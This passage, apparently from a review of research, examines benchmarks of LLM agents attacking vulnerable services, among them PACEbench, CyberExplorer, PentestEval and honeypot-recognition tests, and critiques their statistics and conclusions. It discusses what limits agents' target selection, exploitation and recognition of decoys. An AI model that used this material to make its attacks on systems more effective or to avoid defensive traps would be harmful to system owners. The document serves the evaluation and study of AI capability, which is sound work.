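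PACEbench contains a cleaner comparison, between BK and BN_1. Both tasks have the same three CVEs and the same step limit. The only difference is that BK also includes two benign services, Gitea and WordPress. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this pair. Comparing the two tasks would isolate the effect of the benign services, though testers would need many more than five attempts on each to measure it.

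### Newer models on the same four scenarios

Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of PACEbench's creators work, published results for ten newer models in February 2026. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that they expanded the benchmark to 32 environments. The October edition already had 32, and each of the four scenarios has as many tasks as before, so the main changes seem to be the models and the harness, which is now CAI. The team again allowed five attempts and set limits of 80 and 150 steps.

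| Model | Single | Blended | Chained | Defended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
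| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

All ten models again scored lower on blended tasks than on single ones. Together they solved 60 of 170 single tasks (35%) but captured only 34 of 190 blended flags (18%). Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to non-vulnerable hosts, as they did in October. But even if the models failed completely on the two tasks with benign services, and all 34 flags came from the other five, their success rate on those five would be only 34 of 150 flags (23%). So if the task list is unchanged, as the scores in nineteenths suggest, benign services can't explain the whole drop, and having three vulnerable targets at once, or fewer steps for each, must also have lowered the scores.

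Detailed instructions may also have raised the single scores. The report mentions testing CVEs with both "simple" and "detailed" guidance and says that detailed instructions usually improved results, but it doesn't state which kind the single scores in the table used. If the models had more guidance on single tasks than on blended ones, part of the gap would come from the instructions, as it did when Mai and colleagues removed the hints from AutoPenBench.

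A model's single score is a poor predictor of its blended score. GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 each solved 7 single tasks, but GPT-5.2 captured 7 blended flags and GLM-4.7 captured 4. Gemini 3 Pro solved more single tasks than either but captured only 3 blended flags. These differences are small, so repeating the experiment might change the order.

On the chained tasks, no model completed the full attack that the report describes in detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first system but couldn't move on to the next. The newer models' best chained score was 2 of 15 flags, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet captured 4 of 15 with PACEagent. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chained score with CAI was only about 0.07. Changing the harness apparently made more difference here than changing the model, so these scores don't show that the newer models are worse at chains.

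The text says that no model got past a firewall in the defended tasks, but the table gives three models a score of 0.333 on them, which means one success in three tasks. These models' totals include the successes, so the table is consistent with itself, and the text may be repeating October's finding. With only three defended tasks, each one adds as much to the total as five or six single CVEs. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's total drops from 0.335 to 0.268 and GPT-5.2's from 0.280 to 0.213.

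### Forty vulnerable services on one machine

In PACEbench's blended tasks, an agent has at most five services to investigate. *CyberExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark later renamed CTFExplorer, has 40 on a single virtual machine (a simulated computer). The services are web challenges from competitions such as Google CTF and from the training platform Hack The Box. Each is vulnerable, has its own flag and runs in a separate container, a sealed-off environment that can't communicate with the others. The agent isn't told what the services are, where they are or what is wrong with them.

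The harness makes most of the choice among targets, so this is only a limited test of how well a model chooses among them. A scan lists the open ports, and the harness queues every one and assigns each to its own team of agents. Up to seven agents work on a port, one after another. Each starts with $0.30 to spend on the model, can request up to four extensions, and leaves notes for the next agent. A supervising model suggests what the next agent should try, and after three failures another model begins to criticise the current agent's approach.

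Each service has its own budget, so working on one doesn't reduce the budget for the others, and the model doesn't have to rank them. Because all 40 are vulnerable, it also can't waste a budget on a service that isn't. It mainly has to identify the kind of weakness, decide how long to keep trying, and judge whether a string it has found is really the flag.

Rani and colleagues tested five models. For each model, the table gives the number of distinct flags submitted and how many were correct. It also gives the average number of rounds (exchanges between the agent and its tools) on services that the harness marked as solved and on those it marked as dead ends. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of correct flags.

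| Model | Flags submitted | Correct flags (of 40) | Services marked solved | Rounds if solved | Rounds if dead end | Cost per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 9 (22.5%) | 10 | 18 | 57 | $20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 9 (22.5%) | 16 | 23 | 105 | $3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 (15%) | 22 | 59 | 153 | $9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 5 (12.5%) | 37 | 462 | 1,800 | $10 |
| Qwen3 | 17 | 3 (7.5%) | 20 | 297 | 1,053 | $16 |

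All five models would have passed a test that required one break-in and failed one that required them to exploit everything. With 40 targets, an agent that has a 7.5% chance on each gets into at least one about 96% of the time, provided that the outcomes are independent. The models also rank differently on speed. Qwen3 was the fastest to its first flag and Gemini 3 Pro the slowest, though Gemini 3 Pro captured three times as many correct flags. A defender worried about a single break-in would therefore learn little from the percentages.

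### Do agents persist too long on wrong ideas?

Dead ends took 2.6 to 4.6 times as many rounds as solved services and cost up to 5.1 times as much. They accounted for about 90% of Claude Opus 4.5's cost. Rani and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they hold on to incorrect hypotheses for too long.

The ratios are weak evidence that agents persist too long. An agent stops working on a service once it succeeds, but otherwise continues until it gives up or the budget runs out. Even an agent that always abandoned ideas at the right time would therefore spend longer on its failures. The services it fails on are probably also harder. To show that agents persist too long, testers would have to measure how long they continue with an idea after the evidence shows it is unlikely to work.

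The category "solved" is also unreliable. The appendix lists 22 solved services for GPT-5.2, which submitted only 6 correct flags. The paper doesn't give this count for Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 or DeepSeek-V3, but it can be calculated from the published averages. DeepSeek-V3, for example, averaged 462 rounds on solved services, 1,800 on dead ends and 563 overall, which is possible only if 37 services counted as solved and 3 as dead ends. It had only 5 correct flags, and its dead-end average comes from just those 3 services. So for most of the models, "solved" includes many services where the agent never found the right flag. Only Claude Opus 4.5's figures compare mostly real successes with failures, since 9 of its 10 flags were correct.

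GPT-5.2 agents often gave up, while those running Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly continued until they ran out of money. Persistence sometimes succeeds. In one case that Rani and colleagues describe, five GPT-5.2 agents in a row failed on the same service, and the critic declared the fourth and fifth stuck. The sixth agent then followed an earlier suggestion from the critic and captured the flag, at a total cost of about $4. A rule that cut off long attempts would have saved money on other services but missed this flag.

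Rani and colleagues also varied how they divided the budget. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 10 services with ten agents at $0.15 each, 10 with seven agents at $0.30 and 15 with four agents at $1.00. GPT-5.2 solved 25, 22 and 24 with the same splits. They infer that a few agents with larger budgets may work better for Claude than many with small ones. But these are again "solved" counts rather than correct flags, and the differences for GPT-5.2 are small enough to be due to chance.

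The low scores are not evidence that having 40 services on one machine makes each harder to exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on Cybench, but its challenges are different, and in this test the agent started with only an address, a port and the type of service. Rani and colleagues didn't run the same 40 challenges one at a time with the same harness and information. Such a comparison might show little difference, because the harness already treats each service separately.

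Targets on a real machine can also depend on each other, and then the formulas for independent break-ins don't apply. Rani and colleagues tried three of the models on Hackable II, a public practice machine with a file-transfer service and a web server. An attacker needs access gained through one to make use of the other. None of the three models completed the attack, though Claude Opus 4.5 came closest. Counting two weak services on such a machine overstates the number of ways in, because the only way in requires both.

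## Is the hard part finding the weakness or exploiting it?

When an agent fails on a machine with several services, it may never have worked on a vulnerable one, or it may have worked on one and failed to break in. Both failures appear as zero in a results table, although better target selection would help only with the first and better exploits only with the second.

### Two chances multiplied

For a host with one vulnerable service, the chance of success is a product:

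P(success) = P(the agent tries the vulnerable service within its budget) × P(it exploits the service, given that it tries).

Suppose the hypothetical host from before has eight services instead of ten, one of them vulnerable. The agent again has time to try three, and its exploitation rate is still 60%. If it chooses at random, it succeeds in 3/8 × 0.6 = 22.5% of attempts. If its reconnaissance puts the vulnerable service among its top three 80% of the time, it succeeds in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

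Which part is harder depends on the agent. Perfect target selection would raise the random picker's success rate from 22.5% to 60%, while perfect exploitation would raise it only to 37.5%. The agent with good reconnaissance would gain more from perfect exploitation, which would raise its success rate from 48% to 80%, than from perfect selection, which would raise it to 60%.

The two chances also depend on each other because they share a budget. If the agent divided its effort equally among all eight services, it would be certain to try the vulnerable one, but with only three eighths of the effort it could give each of three services. If every hour of work is equally likely to succeed, its exploitation rate would fall from 60% to 1 − 0.4^(3/8), or about 29%. That is better than picking three services at random and much worse than picking them well. But if the exploit needs a long stretch of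 uninterrupted work, an agent that spreads its effort this way never succeeds.

"Finding the weakness" can mean choosing the right service or diagnosing what is wrong with it. The first probability in the formula includes choosing, and the second includes diagnosis. The studies that separate finding from exploiting mostly give the agent one target at a time, so they measure diagnosis and provide little evidence about the effect of extra services.

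### What changes when agents are told the weakness

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, built 70 web testbeds, each a vulnerable application in its own container. An agent first has to name the CVE. If it names the wrong one or none, the test gives it the correct identifier before the exploitation phase, so its ability to exploit the vulnerability can be measured even when it fails to identify it.

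The identification rate is the share of testbeds for which the agent names the correct CVE. The exploitation rate is the share of testbeds in the second phase where the agent achieves the expected effect, such as control of the machine. Every testbed enters that phase, so both rates have the same denominator.

Yu and colleagues conclude that agents succeed up to 90.0% of the time when they have accurate information about the vulnerability, but find only about 50% of vulnerabilities themselves. For the 90.0% figure, agents had the CVE's identifier and a knowledge base with templates for demonstrating the exploits, whereas the 50% is the identification rate without the knowledge base. The table gives both rates under both conditions for five open-source agents, all running Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 vulnerabilities.

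| Agent | Identified, no knowledge base | Exploited, no knowledge base | Identified, with knowledge base | Exploited, with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 27 (54%) | 33 (66%) | 45 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| CyberStrikeAI | 29 (58%) | 29 (58%) | 43 (86%) | 40 (80%) |
| RedAmon | 28 (56%) | 29 (58%) | 43 (86%) | 37 (74%) |
| Decepticon | 24 (48%) | 24 (48%) | 44 (88%) | 35 (70%) |
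| NeuroSploit | 26 (52%) | 27 (54%) | 42 (84%) | 31 (62%) |
| All five (of 250) | 134 (54%) | 142 (57%) | 217 (87%) | 188 (75%) |

The 40-point gap disappears when identification and exploitation are compared under the same condition, either with or without the knowledge base. Without it, the two were about equally hard for the agents. With it, exploitation was harder for four of the five agents and no easier for Hexstrike-AI. Results were similar on all 70 testbeds, where two of the agents ran with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The identification rate was 52% and the exploitation rate 54% without the knowledge base, compared with 85% and 75% with it.

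Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent without the knowledge base failed to identify a weakness but exploited it once given the identifier. These cases probably come from the 250 pairs of agent and testbed in the table. If so, the other 91 successes were on weaknesses the agents had identified themselves, which means the agents exploited 91 of the 134 weaknesses they had found (68%) and 51 of the 116 they had missed (44%).

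The weaknesses that agents miss tend to be harder for them to exploit, so multiplying an improved identification rate by the current 68% exploitation rate would overstate how much an agent would gain from better reconnaissance. The same figures imply that the agents would have identified and exploited 36% of the weaknesses without help, compared with 57% when the test supplied the identifiers they lacked.

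Naming a CVE is an imperfect measure of finding a weakness. An agent that understands a flaw well enough to exploit it but doesn't recall its CVE number counts as having missed it. Wrong guesses don't lower the identification rate as long as the agent also names the right CVE. The knowledge base makes identification easier too, because it includes information for recognising software and its version. If it covers few vulnerabilities besides those in the test, the agent only has to pick from a short list.

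In older results with GPT-4o, more of the difficulty was in exploitation. Even with a description of the weakness, agents in *CVE-Bench* (2025) exploited at most 25% of the real web vulnerabilities, compared with at most 13% without one. In two of AutoPenBench's access-control exercises, Gioacchini and colleagues saw GPT-4o identify the faulty configuration and then fail to exploit it.

### PentestEval, stage by stage

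*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into smaller stages, with reference answers written by experts for each one. Its 12 scenarios are mostly web systems modelled on real incidents. Each contains between 5 and 94 known weaknesses, and an attacker typically has to take several steps in the right order to gain control. A model therefore has to choose well, although among weaknesses in one system rather than hosts on a network.

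Yang and colleagues gave the benchmark's 346 tasks to nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7. At each stage, the model received the experts' answer to the previous stage, so a mistake at one stage didn't carry over to the next.

| Stage | What the model has to do | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Nothing: fixed scanning tools do this | None | None |
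| Weakness gathering | Search for weaknesses that may affect the target | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Weakness filtering | Discard those whose conditions the target doesn't meet | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 |
| Attack decision-making | Rank the weaknesses by what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' ranking | 0.25 |
| Exploit generation | Write an exploit for a given weakness | Share of exploits that work | 0.26 |
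| Exploit revision | Repair an exploit that doesn't run | Share of errors repaired | About 0.6 |

Agreement combines the correlation between the two rankings with the overlap between their top choices. Overlap is the number of weaknesses on both lists of top choices divided by the number on at least one. Revision fixes only syntax errors, so a revised exploit runs but doesn't necessarily work.

Multiplying these scores does not give the chance of completing an attack, because they are not probabilities of passing each stage. The product of the first four is about 1%, but a simple pipeline that ran the stages in order with GPT-4o succeeded in 31% of complete attacks. An attacker needs only one route to the goal, so a list that omits half of the weaknesses can still be enough.

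Yang and colleagues replaced the pipeline's answers with the experts', one stage after another, to find out where it was failing. They ran each version three times per scenario, for a total of 36 runs.

| Answers supplied by experts | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Weakness gathering | 50% |
| Gathering and filtering | 53% |
| Gathering, filtering and attack decisions | 67% |

In the formula, 31% is 0.46 × 0.67. With GPT-4o, the pipeline lost more than half of its potential successes by gathering the wrong weaknesses or choosing badly among them, so finding and choosing were the harder part here. Exploitation was also difficult, since the pipeline failed in a third of runs even when experts had selected the weaknesses.

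The experts' lists of weaknesses added about seven successes, and their attack decisions then added about five more. A difference of two in 36 runs is too small to show which stage is harder, though Yang and colleagues single out attack decisions as a major bottleneck. Their reported success rates for the three versions with expert help, 50%, 53% and 67%, also conflict with their counts of scenarios solved in all three runs and in only some of them, which imply rates of at least 56%, 58% and 72%. The help improved results on either set of figures.

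The failures at each stage had different causes. Models found weaknesses that had CVE numbers far more easily. Average overlap with the experts was 0.61 and 0.44 in the two scenarios where every weakness had one, but below 0.10 in three scenarios where most had none. Models also missed well-documented flaws in the target application because they concentrated on the framework it was built with. About half of the filtering errors came from misreading version ranges written in symbols, though the models read these ranges correctly when they were written in plain words.

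When choosing what to attack, models judged each weakness separately and overlooked that some were useful only after others. For example, an attacker may have to log in before using a flaw in the administrator's pages. Rankings based on published severity scores agreed with the experts about as well (0.245) as the average model did. Telling the models the goal of the next step raised their agreement from 0.25 to 0.50, while asking them to reason step by step raised it only to 0.31.

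Exploit generation often failed over details. Nearly half of the failed exploits left out required parameters. GPT-4o supplied four of the twelve parameters that one exploit needed.

The stages might limit other models differently. Claude 3.7 had the best scores for gathering and filtering, but only 11% of its exploits worked, compared with 44% of Qwen-Max's. Such comparisons are shaky, however, because the exploit scores include an impossible result. Only 1% of Qwen-Max's command-line exploits reportedly ran without syntax errors, yet 95% reportedly worked, and the published definitions treat both figures as shares of all exploits.

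Existing agents did no better than the simple pipeline, and some did worse. With GPT-4o, PentestAgent succeeded in 3% of runs and VulnBot in 6%. An automated version of PentestGPT reached 31%, and human experts who carried out PentestGPT's suggestions reached 39%. The scanner Nuclei, which checks for known weaknesses without using a language model, succeeded in 11%.

### One website or a whole domain

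Neither of these benchmarks varies how many places the agent has to search, but a joint study by two security companies does. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* and Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* both describe the experiment, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second half of 2025. The companies built ten websites with weaknesses modelled on real incidents and hid a flag behind each. In the narrow condition, an agent received one site and had to find and exploit its weakness. In the broad condition, it received the domain that hosted all the sites and had to decide where to look.

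With a narrow scope, every model solved the same nine of the ten challenges. Counting failed runs, six cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10. With a broad scope, the agents often found several flags in a run but didn't solve all nine challenges. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still between $1 and $10.

The broad condition therefore yielded 40% to 50% as many flags for the same money. This probably understates the loss on harder challenges, because a challenge that no agent solves has no cost per success to compare. Neither company reports how many broad runs it did or how many flags the agents found in them, so the fall in the success rate is unknown.

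This is better evidence about choosing targets than the other studies offer, because the sites stayed the same while the scope changed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of harmless services, since all ten sites had a weakness. The agents had to divide their effort among several real targets, much like the agents in PACEbench's blended tasks. It is also unclear whether they knew there were ten flags, which would have given them a reason to continue after finding the first few. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* describes the broad task as finding all ten flags, while Irregular describes it as finding vulnerabilities across the whole attack surface.

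Irregular attributes the worse results to how the agents spread their effort. They jumped between subdomains, tested for superficial problems and were less likely to pursue promising leads in depth, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after finding something interesting. Irregular observed this in the agents' logs rather than testing it with an experiment that changed their strategy.

Finding the weakness was also the main difficulty in some of the narrow tasks. On one site, anyone who guessed a folder's name could open it, but the agents failed whenever the name was missing from their own word lists. In the one challenge that nobody solved, the necessary password was in a public code repository outside the site, and the agents never looked there. By contrast, one agent recognised another site's software from the form of an error page and captured the flag in six steps. Agents seem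 to find weaknesses quickly when the evidence looks familiar, and to struggle when they have to search more widely.

### How extra services could lower success

With a fixed budget, such as PACEbench's step limits, an agent has less time for each service when there are more of them. The higher costs in the broad condition are consistent with this. But none of these studies compares few and many services while holding the time per service constant. Such a comparison would show how much of the loss remains when time isn't short.

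Extra services also produce output that can crowd out what the agent learned earlier. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and three more elaborate systems on practice machines. They saw agents repeat commands they had already completed and retry subtasks without considering the earlier outcome. This was most evident in systems whose parts didn't share memory properly. The paper plots the cumulative number of such errors over an attempt. A cumulative count can only rise, so the rising line doesn't by itself show that errors become more frequent.

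Yu and colleagues' comparison of models may show the same problem. CyberStrikeAI keeps everything in one shared space, and replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 lowered its successful exploits from 54 to 45 of 70, even with the knowledge base. Hexstrike-AI separates the output of its tools from its planning, and the same change lowered its successes only from 57 to 54. Yu and colleagues blame GPT-5's loss of focus in long error messages. This explanation is plausible but not established, because a rough 95% interval for the change in CyberStrikeAI's success rate runs from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 2. TermiAgent did much worse without selective memory, which is stronger evidence that context matters, though its losses were no worse on hosts with many services.

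An agent can also commit to a wrong lead. Irregular describes a real security incident investigation in which an agent received a few directories from an initial scan of a server. It spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on them, assuming that they hid a sophisticated flaw. A human investigator then ran a wider search and found an exposed management page in about five minutes. This is a single case, and the human had the advantage of having watched the agent fail and knowing where not to look.

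PentestEval contains a milder example. After an initial break-in revealed part of a web application's source code, the simple pipeline found a second weakness in that code. PentestGPT received the same code but kept trying other approaches, and found the weakness only after those failed. With more services, it might have run out of budget before returning to the right one.

The opposite mistake is giving up too soon, which has the least evidence. The broad-scope agents left promising leads unexplored, but they may have been right to move on given what they knew. Flags probably also make agents more persistent. Irregular notes that agents with a clear condition for success keep working after partial progress, while those without one report more false positives (weaknesses that aren't there) and exaggerate minor findings. On a real network, an agent might stop after a discovery that a flag-based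 test would have shown to be worthless.

In Irregular's study, how widely agents searched seems to have depended on their instructions. An agent given a few directories as a starting point searched too narrowly, while agents given a whole domain searched too widely.

### Irrelevant material outside security

Experiments on reasoning tasks unrelated to security support the idea that irrelevant material can mislead a model even when time isn't short. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on 11 datasets. They added an unrelated document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative" (a passage generated to resemble the question without helping to answer it). Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with unrelated documents and to 48.0 with hard negatives. The more closely the added text resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned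 and the less accurate they became. Giving them tools improved their results on clean problems but worsened them on noisy ones.

The largest reported drop, 81% for a small DeepSeek model, is partly due to how the scores were averaged. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores, and this model's score on one dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the model's drop is 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop with hard negatives is 29% instead of 38%.

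The size of these effects doesn't carry over to agents that attack computers. The added passages were fixed text that the models couldn't investigate, whereas an agent can send a request to a suspicious service and use the reply to rule it out. The models also didn't have to divide a budget among targets. And a hard negative is more like a decoy than like a benign service.

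## Can agents recognise a decoy when they are shown one?

According to *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), a good decoy, unlike a benign service, looks more promising than the real target, so an attacker may use much of a limited budget on it. Agents may have an advantage over older attack scripts because an agent can reconsider if something looks fake, whereas a script may keep attacking the host it has selected.

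In a recognition test, the model reads a description of a system, or the output of a few probes, and judges which parts are vulnerable, secure or fake. In a live attack, the agent has a goal and a budget, comes across decoys as it works, and may set off an alarm by interacting with one. Recognition tests need few resources and make it easy to show many models the same decoys. But in a live attack, a model may still attack a decoy that it recognised in the test, or never reach one that it had judged worth attacking.

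### Honeyquest for LLMs

The largest recognition test uses *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024), a questionnaire designed for people. It contains 174 text snapshots of the kind an attacker sees during reconnaissance, such as file listings and web server responses. Eighty are neutral, 23 contain a real weakness, and 71 contain a trap, sometimes alongside a real weakness. Participants mark the lines they would attack and the lines they would avoid as traps, or leave everything unmarked. They take the bait if they mark a trap for attack.

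Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave the same snapshots to 21 models from 10 providers and compared the results with those of the 47 people in the original study. Their preprint, *Honeyquest for LLMs*, covers 10,962 decisions, which is exactly 21 × 174 × 3, so each model presumably answered each of the 174 snapshots three times. Their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells security products and summarises the preprint in a white paper called *Hacking the Hackers*.

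| | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a planted trap for attack | 37% | 78.5% |
| – in file listings | 42% | 82% |
| – in server configuration files | 54% | 87% |
| – in web server responses | 36% | 84% |
| – in logs of web requests | 30% | 70% |
| Marked a genuine weakness for attack | 44% | 77.6% |
| Marked something for attack in a neutral snapshot | 44% | Not in the white paper |
| Change in marking a genuine weakness when a trap was added | −22% | +9.9% (not significant) |

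The models fell for decoys about twice as often as the humans did, but they also found far more of the real weaknesses. Kimi K2 Thinking fell for decoys least often, at 61%, while four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest rate, at 92%.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026) overstates the skill of the people it compares with the models. The white paper describes its 47 participants as red-teamers, people who attack systems to test their defences, but 12 were capture-the-flag players and 35 were security professionals, most of whom build security products. It also claims that every model took the bait more often than "the best human attackers", but the human figure of 37% is the average over all the participants. The company's web page for the paper more accurately calls this figure the human baseline.

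The white paper seems to reverse the human figures in another comparison. It reports that models took obvious bait, such as passwords and keys, 83–100% of the time, while humans recognised the same bait 46–66% of the time. In the original results, humans took a password file 46% of the time and a private key 66% of the time, and they marked the password file as a trap in 49% of answers. The models still did worse, but the humans were less wary than the white paper suggests.

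Prinos, Brush and Denton conclude that more capable models are no better at resisting traps, but their figures are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for the traps 92% of the time, compared with 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8. The rate also dropped from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. However, Kimi K2.5 fell for them 92% of the time, far more often than Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Is a marked line an attack?

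Marking a line in the questionnaire has no consequences. In a file listing, for example, an attack mark may mean only that the participant would like to examine a file. Kahlhofer and colleagues also note that it is often impossible to tell a risk from a trap without more context, so they don't score whether participants classify a snapshot correctly.

A model that marks a suspicious line as worth looking at may be making a reasonable choice. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the line is a trap, looking is still worthwhile when a mistake has no penalty, but it would have good reason to stay away if an alarm would end the attack.

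The test also differed from an agent's normal setting because each model received one fixed prompt and answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, according to a summary by the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*. hrbrmstr also reports that Prinos, Brush and Denton call for follow-up work that tests the models within an agent harness.

Marking one line didn't leave the models with less time for another, which matters most for the last row of the table. Humans marked the genuine weakness in 87 of 216 paired answers without a trap and in 68 of 216 with one, so the trap drew some of their attention away. Prinos, Brush and Denton found no such effect in models, and explain that an agent working in parallel takes both the bait and the real target. But the models weren't attacking anything. An agent that can work on only three services would have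 to skip another service to attack a decoy.

### Worse judgement or more marks?

The models might have marked more traps because they marked more lines of every kind. The number of traps a reader marks depends on two separate things, discrimination and threshold. Discrimination is the ability to tell weaknesses from traps and ordinary lines. The threshold is how suspicious or promising a line has to look before the reader marks it, so a reader with a low threshold marks anything that might be worth a look.

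Suppose there are ten snapshots of twelve lines each, and every snapshot contains one genuine weakness, one trap and ten ordinary lines.

| Reader | Lines marked | Weaknesses marked (of 10) | Traps marked (of 10) | Ordinary lines marked (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 18 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Same reader, liberal threshold | 50 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Better discrimination, strict threshold | 18 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

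In the second row, the reader finds twice as many weaknesses and falls for twice as many traps as in the first, but is no better or worse at telling them apart. The results for humans and models differ in much the same way.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies such decisions, has a standard measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(share of weaknesses marked) − z(share of traps marked),

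where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the humans, d′ is −0.15 − (−0.33) = 0.18, and for the models it is 0.76 − 0.79 = −0.03. Both are close to zero, which means that neither group was good at telling weaknesses from traps. The usual measure of the threshold is minus the average of the two z values. It is 0.24 for the humans and −0.77 for the models, a full standard deviation more liberal. This is a rough calculation, since it pools different people and models, and most of the weaknesses and traps were in different snapshots. It does suggest that the 37% and the 78.5% reflect a difference in willingness to mark lines much more than a difference in the ability to spot traps.

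The calculation leaves out ordinary lines. The models may be very good at picking out anything related to security, whether genuine or planted, and rarely mark anything else, or they may mark half the lines they see. Random marking can't explain the result. The published share of lines that are traps suggests that snapshots average about twelve lines, so a model marking at random would need to mark about nine of them to hit the trap 78.5% of the time. Some skill combined with a moderate readiness to mark lines could explain it, though. The share of neutral snapshots in which models marked something would help to settle this, but the white paper doesn't report it, although the study should contain about 5,000 answers on such snapshots.

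The instructions may also have affected the threshold. Both groups had to mark lines worth attacking and lines that looked like traps, so the models knew traps were possible. The humans worked through eight tutorial snapshots and took a median of 19 seconds per answer. They could stop whenever they liked, and half answered 59 snapshots or fewer. They placed 1.8 marks per answer on average, and some later said it was better to mark too much than too little. The models had to fill in a fixed answer format, which may have encouraged longer lists. The white paper doesn't reproduce the prompt, so readers can't check how closely it matched the humans' instructions.

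### Naming a trap and marking it anyway

According to the white paper, models often attack traps they have recognised. When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it marked the trap for attack 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and attacked 68%.

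These figures don't rule out an effect of awareness. The rate after a model had named a trap was about five percentage points below the overall rate of 78.5%. Across the 21 models, the correlation between naming traps and taking them was 0.08, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.49, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction.

It is also unclear what counted as recognition. The white paper illustrates the claim with three extracts from the models' reasoning, and none of them clearly fits it:

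- Opus 4.8 marked a planted line after writing that nothing in the snapshot was "shaped like deliberate bait". This is a failure to recognise the trap.
- Kimi K2.5 dismissed two lines as decoys and then attacked a different one, which was the planted trap.
- Claude Opus 4.7 considered whether an outdated web server might be a honeypot and decided to probe it. Kahlhofer and colleagues list that server version among the genuine weaknesses, so the mark was probably correct.

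Another example does fit the claim, because the model calls a password file an obvious honeypot and marks it anyway. But if a program or a rater counted every mention of bait as recognition, the 73.4% would include many cases in which the model suspected the wrong line or none at all.

Horizon3.ai advises defenders to plant conspicuous traps widely and use them as alarms. This may be good advice, but it assumes that agents in a live attack will touch the same things that models mark in a questionnaire. hrbrmstr points to conflicting evidence from a live experiment, in which merely telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success.

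### Rouxii: identification with and without clues

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tests recognition on running services instead of text snapshots. The agent chooses from a fixed set of probes, reads the results and classifies each service as a honeypot, real or absent. In one version the model receives only the raw results, while in the other the harness adds known signs of honeypots, an explanation of what they mean and a classification rule. Both versions use the same models, probes and targets.

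The team used three open-source honeypot programs, which imitate a remote-login service, an industrial controller and a fuel-tank gauge. Together they present five services. The team combined these with a real remote-login service in eleven setups and ran each setup twelve times with each of three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. Across these runs, each version of the agent faced 1,008 honeypot services.

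| Honeypot service | Identified without clues | Identified with clues |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Web page of the industrial controller | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| Three industrial protocols | 9 of 648 (1%) | 623 of 648 (96%) |
| All | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |

The improvement is too large to be chance, but the 1,008 encounters were with the same three honeypot programs, and the clues covered those programs. The experiment shows what happens when an attacker already has a description of the decoys in use. It doesn't measure how well the agents would recognise an unfamiliar decoy.

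False alarms were rare, though the evidence comes from a single real service, used for remote login. The agent wrongly called it a honeypot in 7 of 142 classifications (4.9%) without clues and in 1 of 142 (0.7%) with clues. More correct identifications with fewer false alarms would mean the agent had become better at telling decoys from real services, because merely becoming more willing to call a service a honeypot would raise both figures. The drop from seven to one is small enough to be chance, but false alarms clearly did not rise along with correct identifications.

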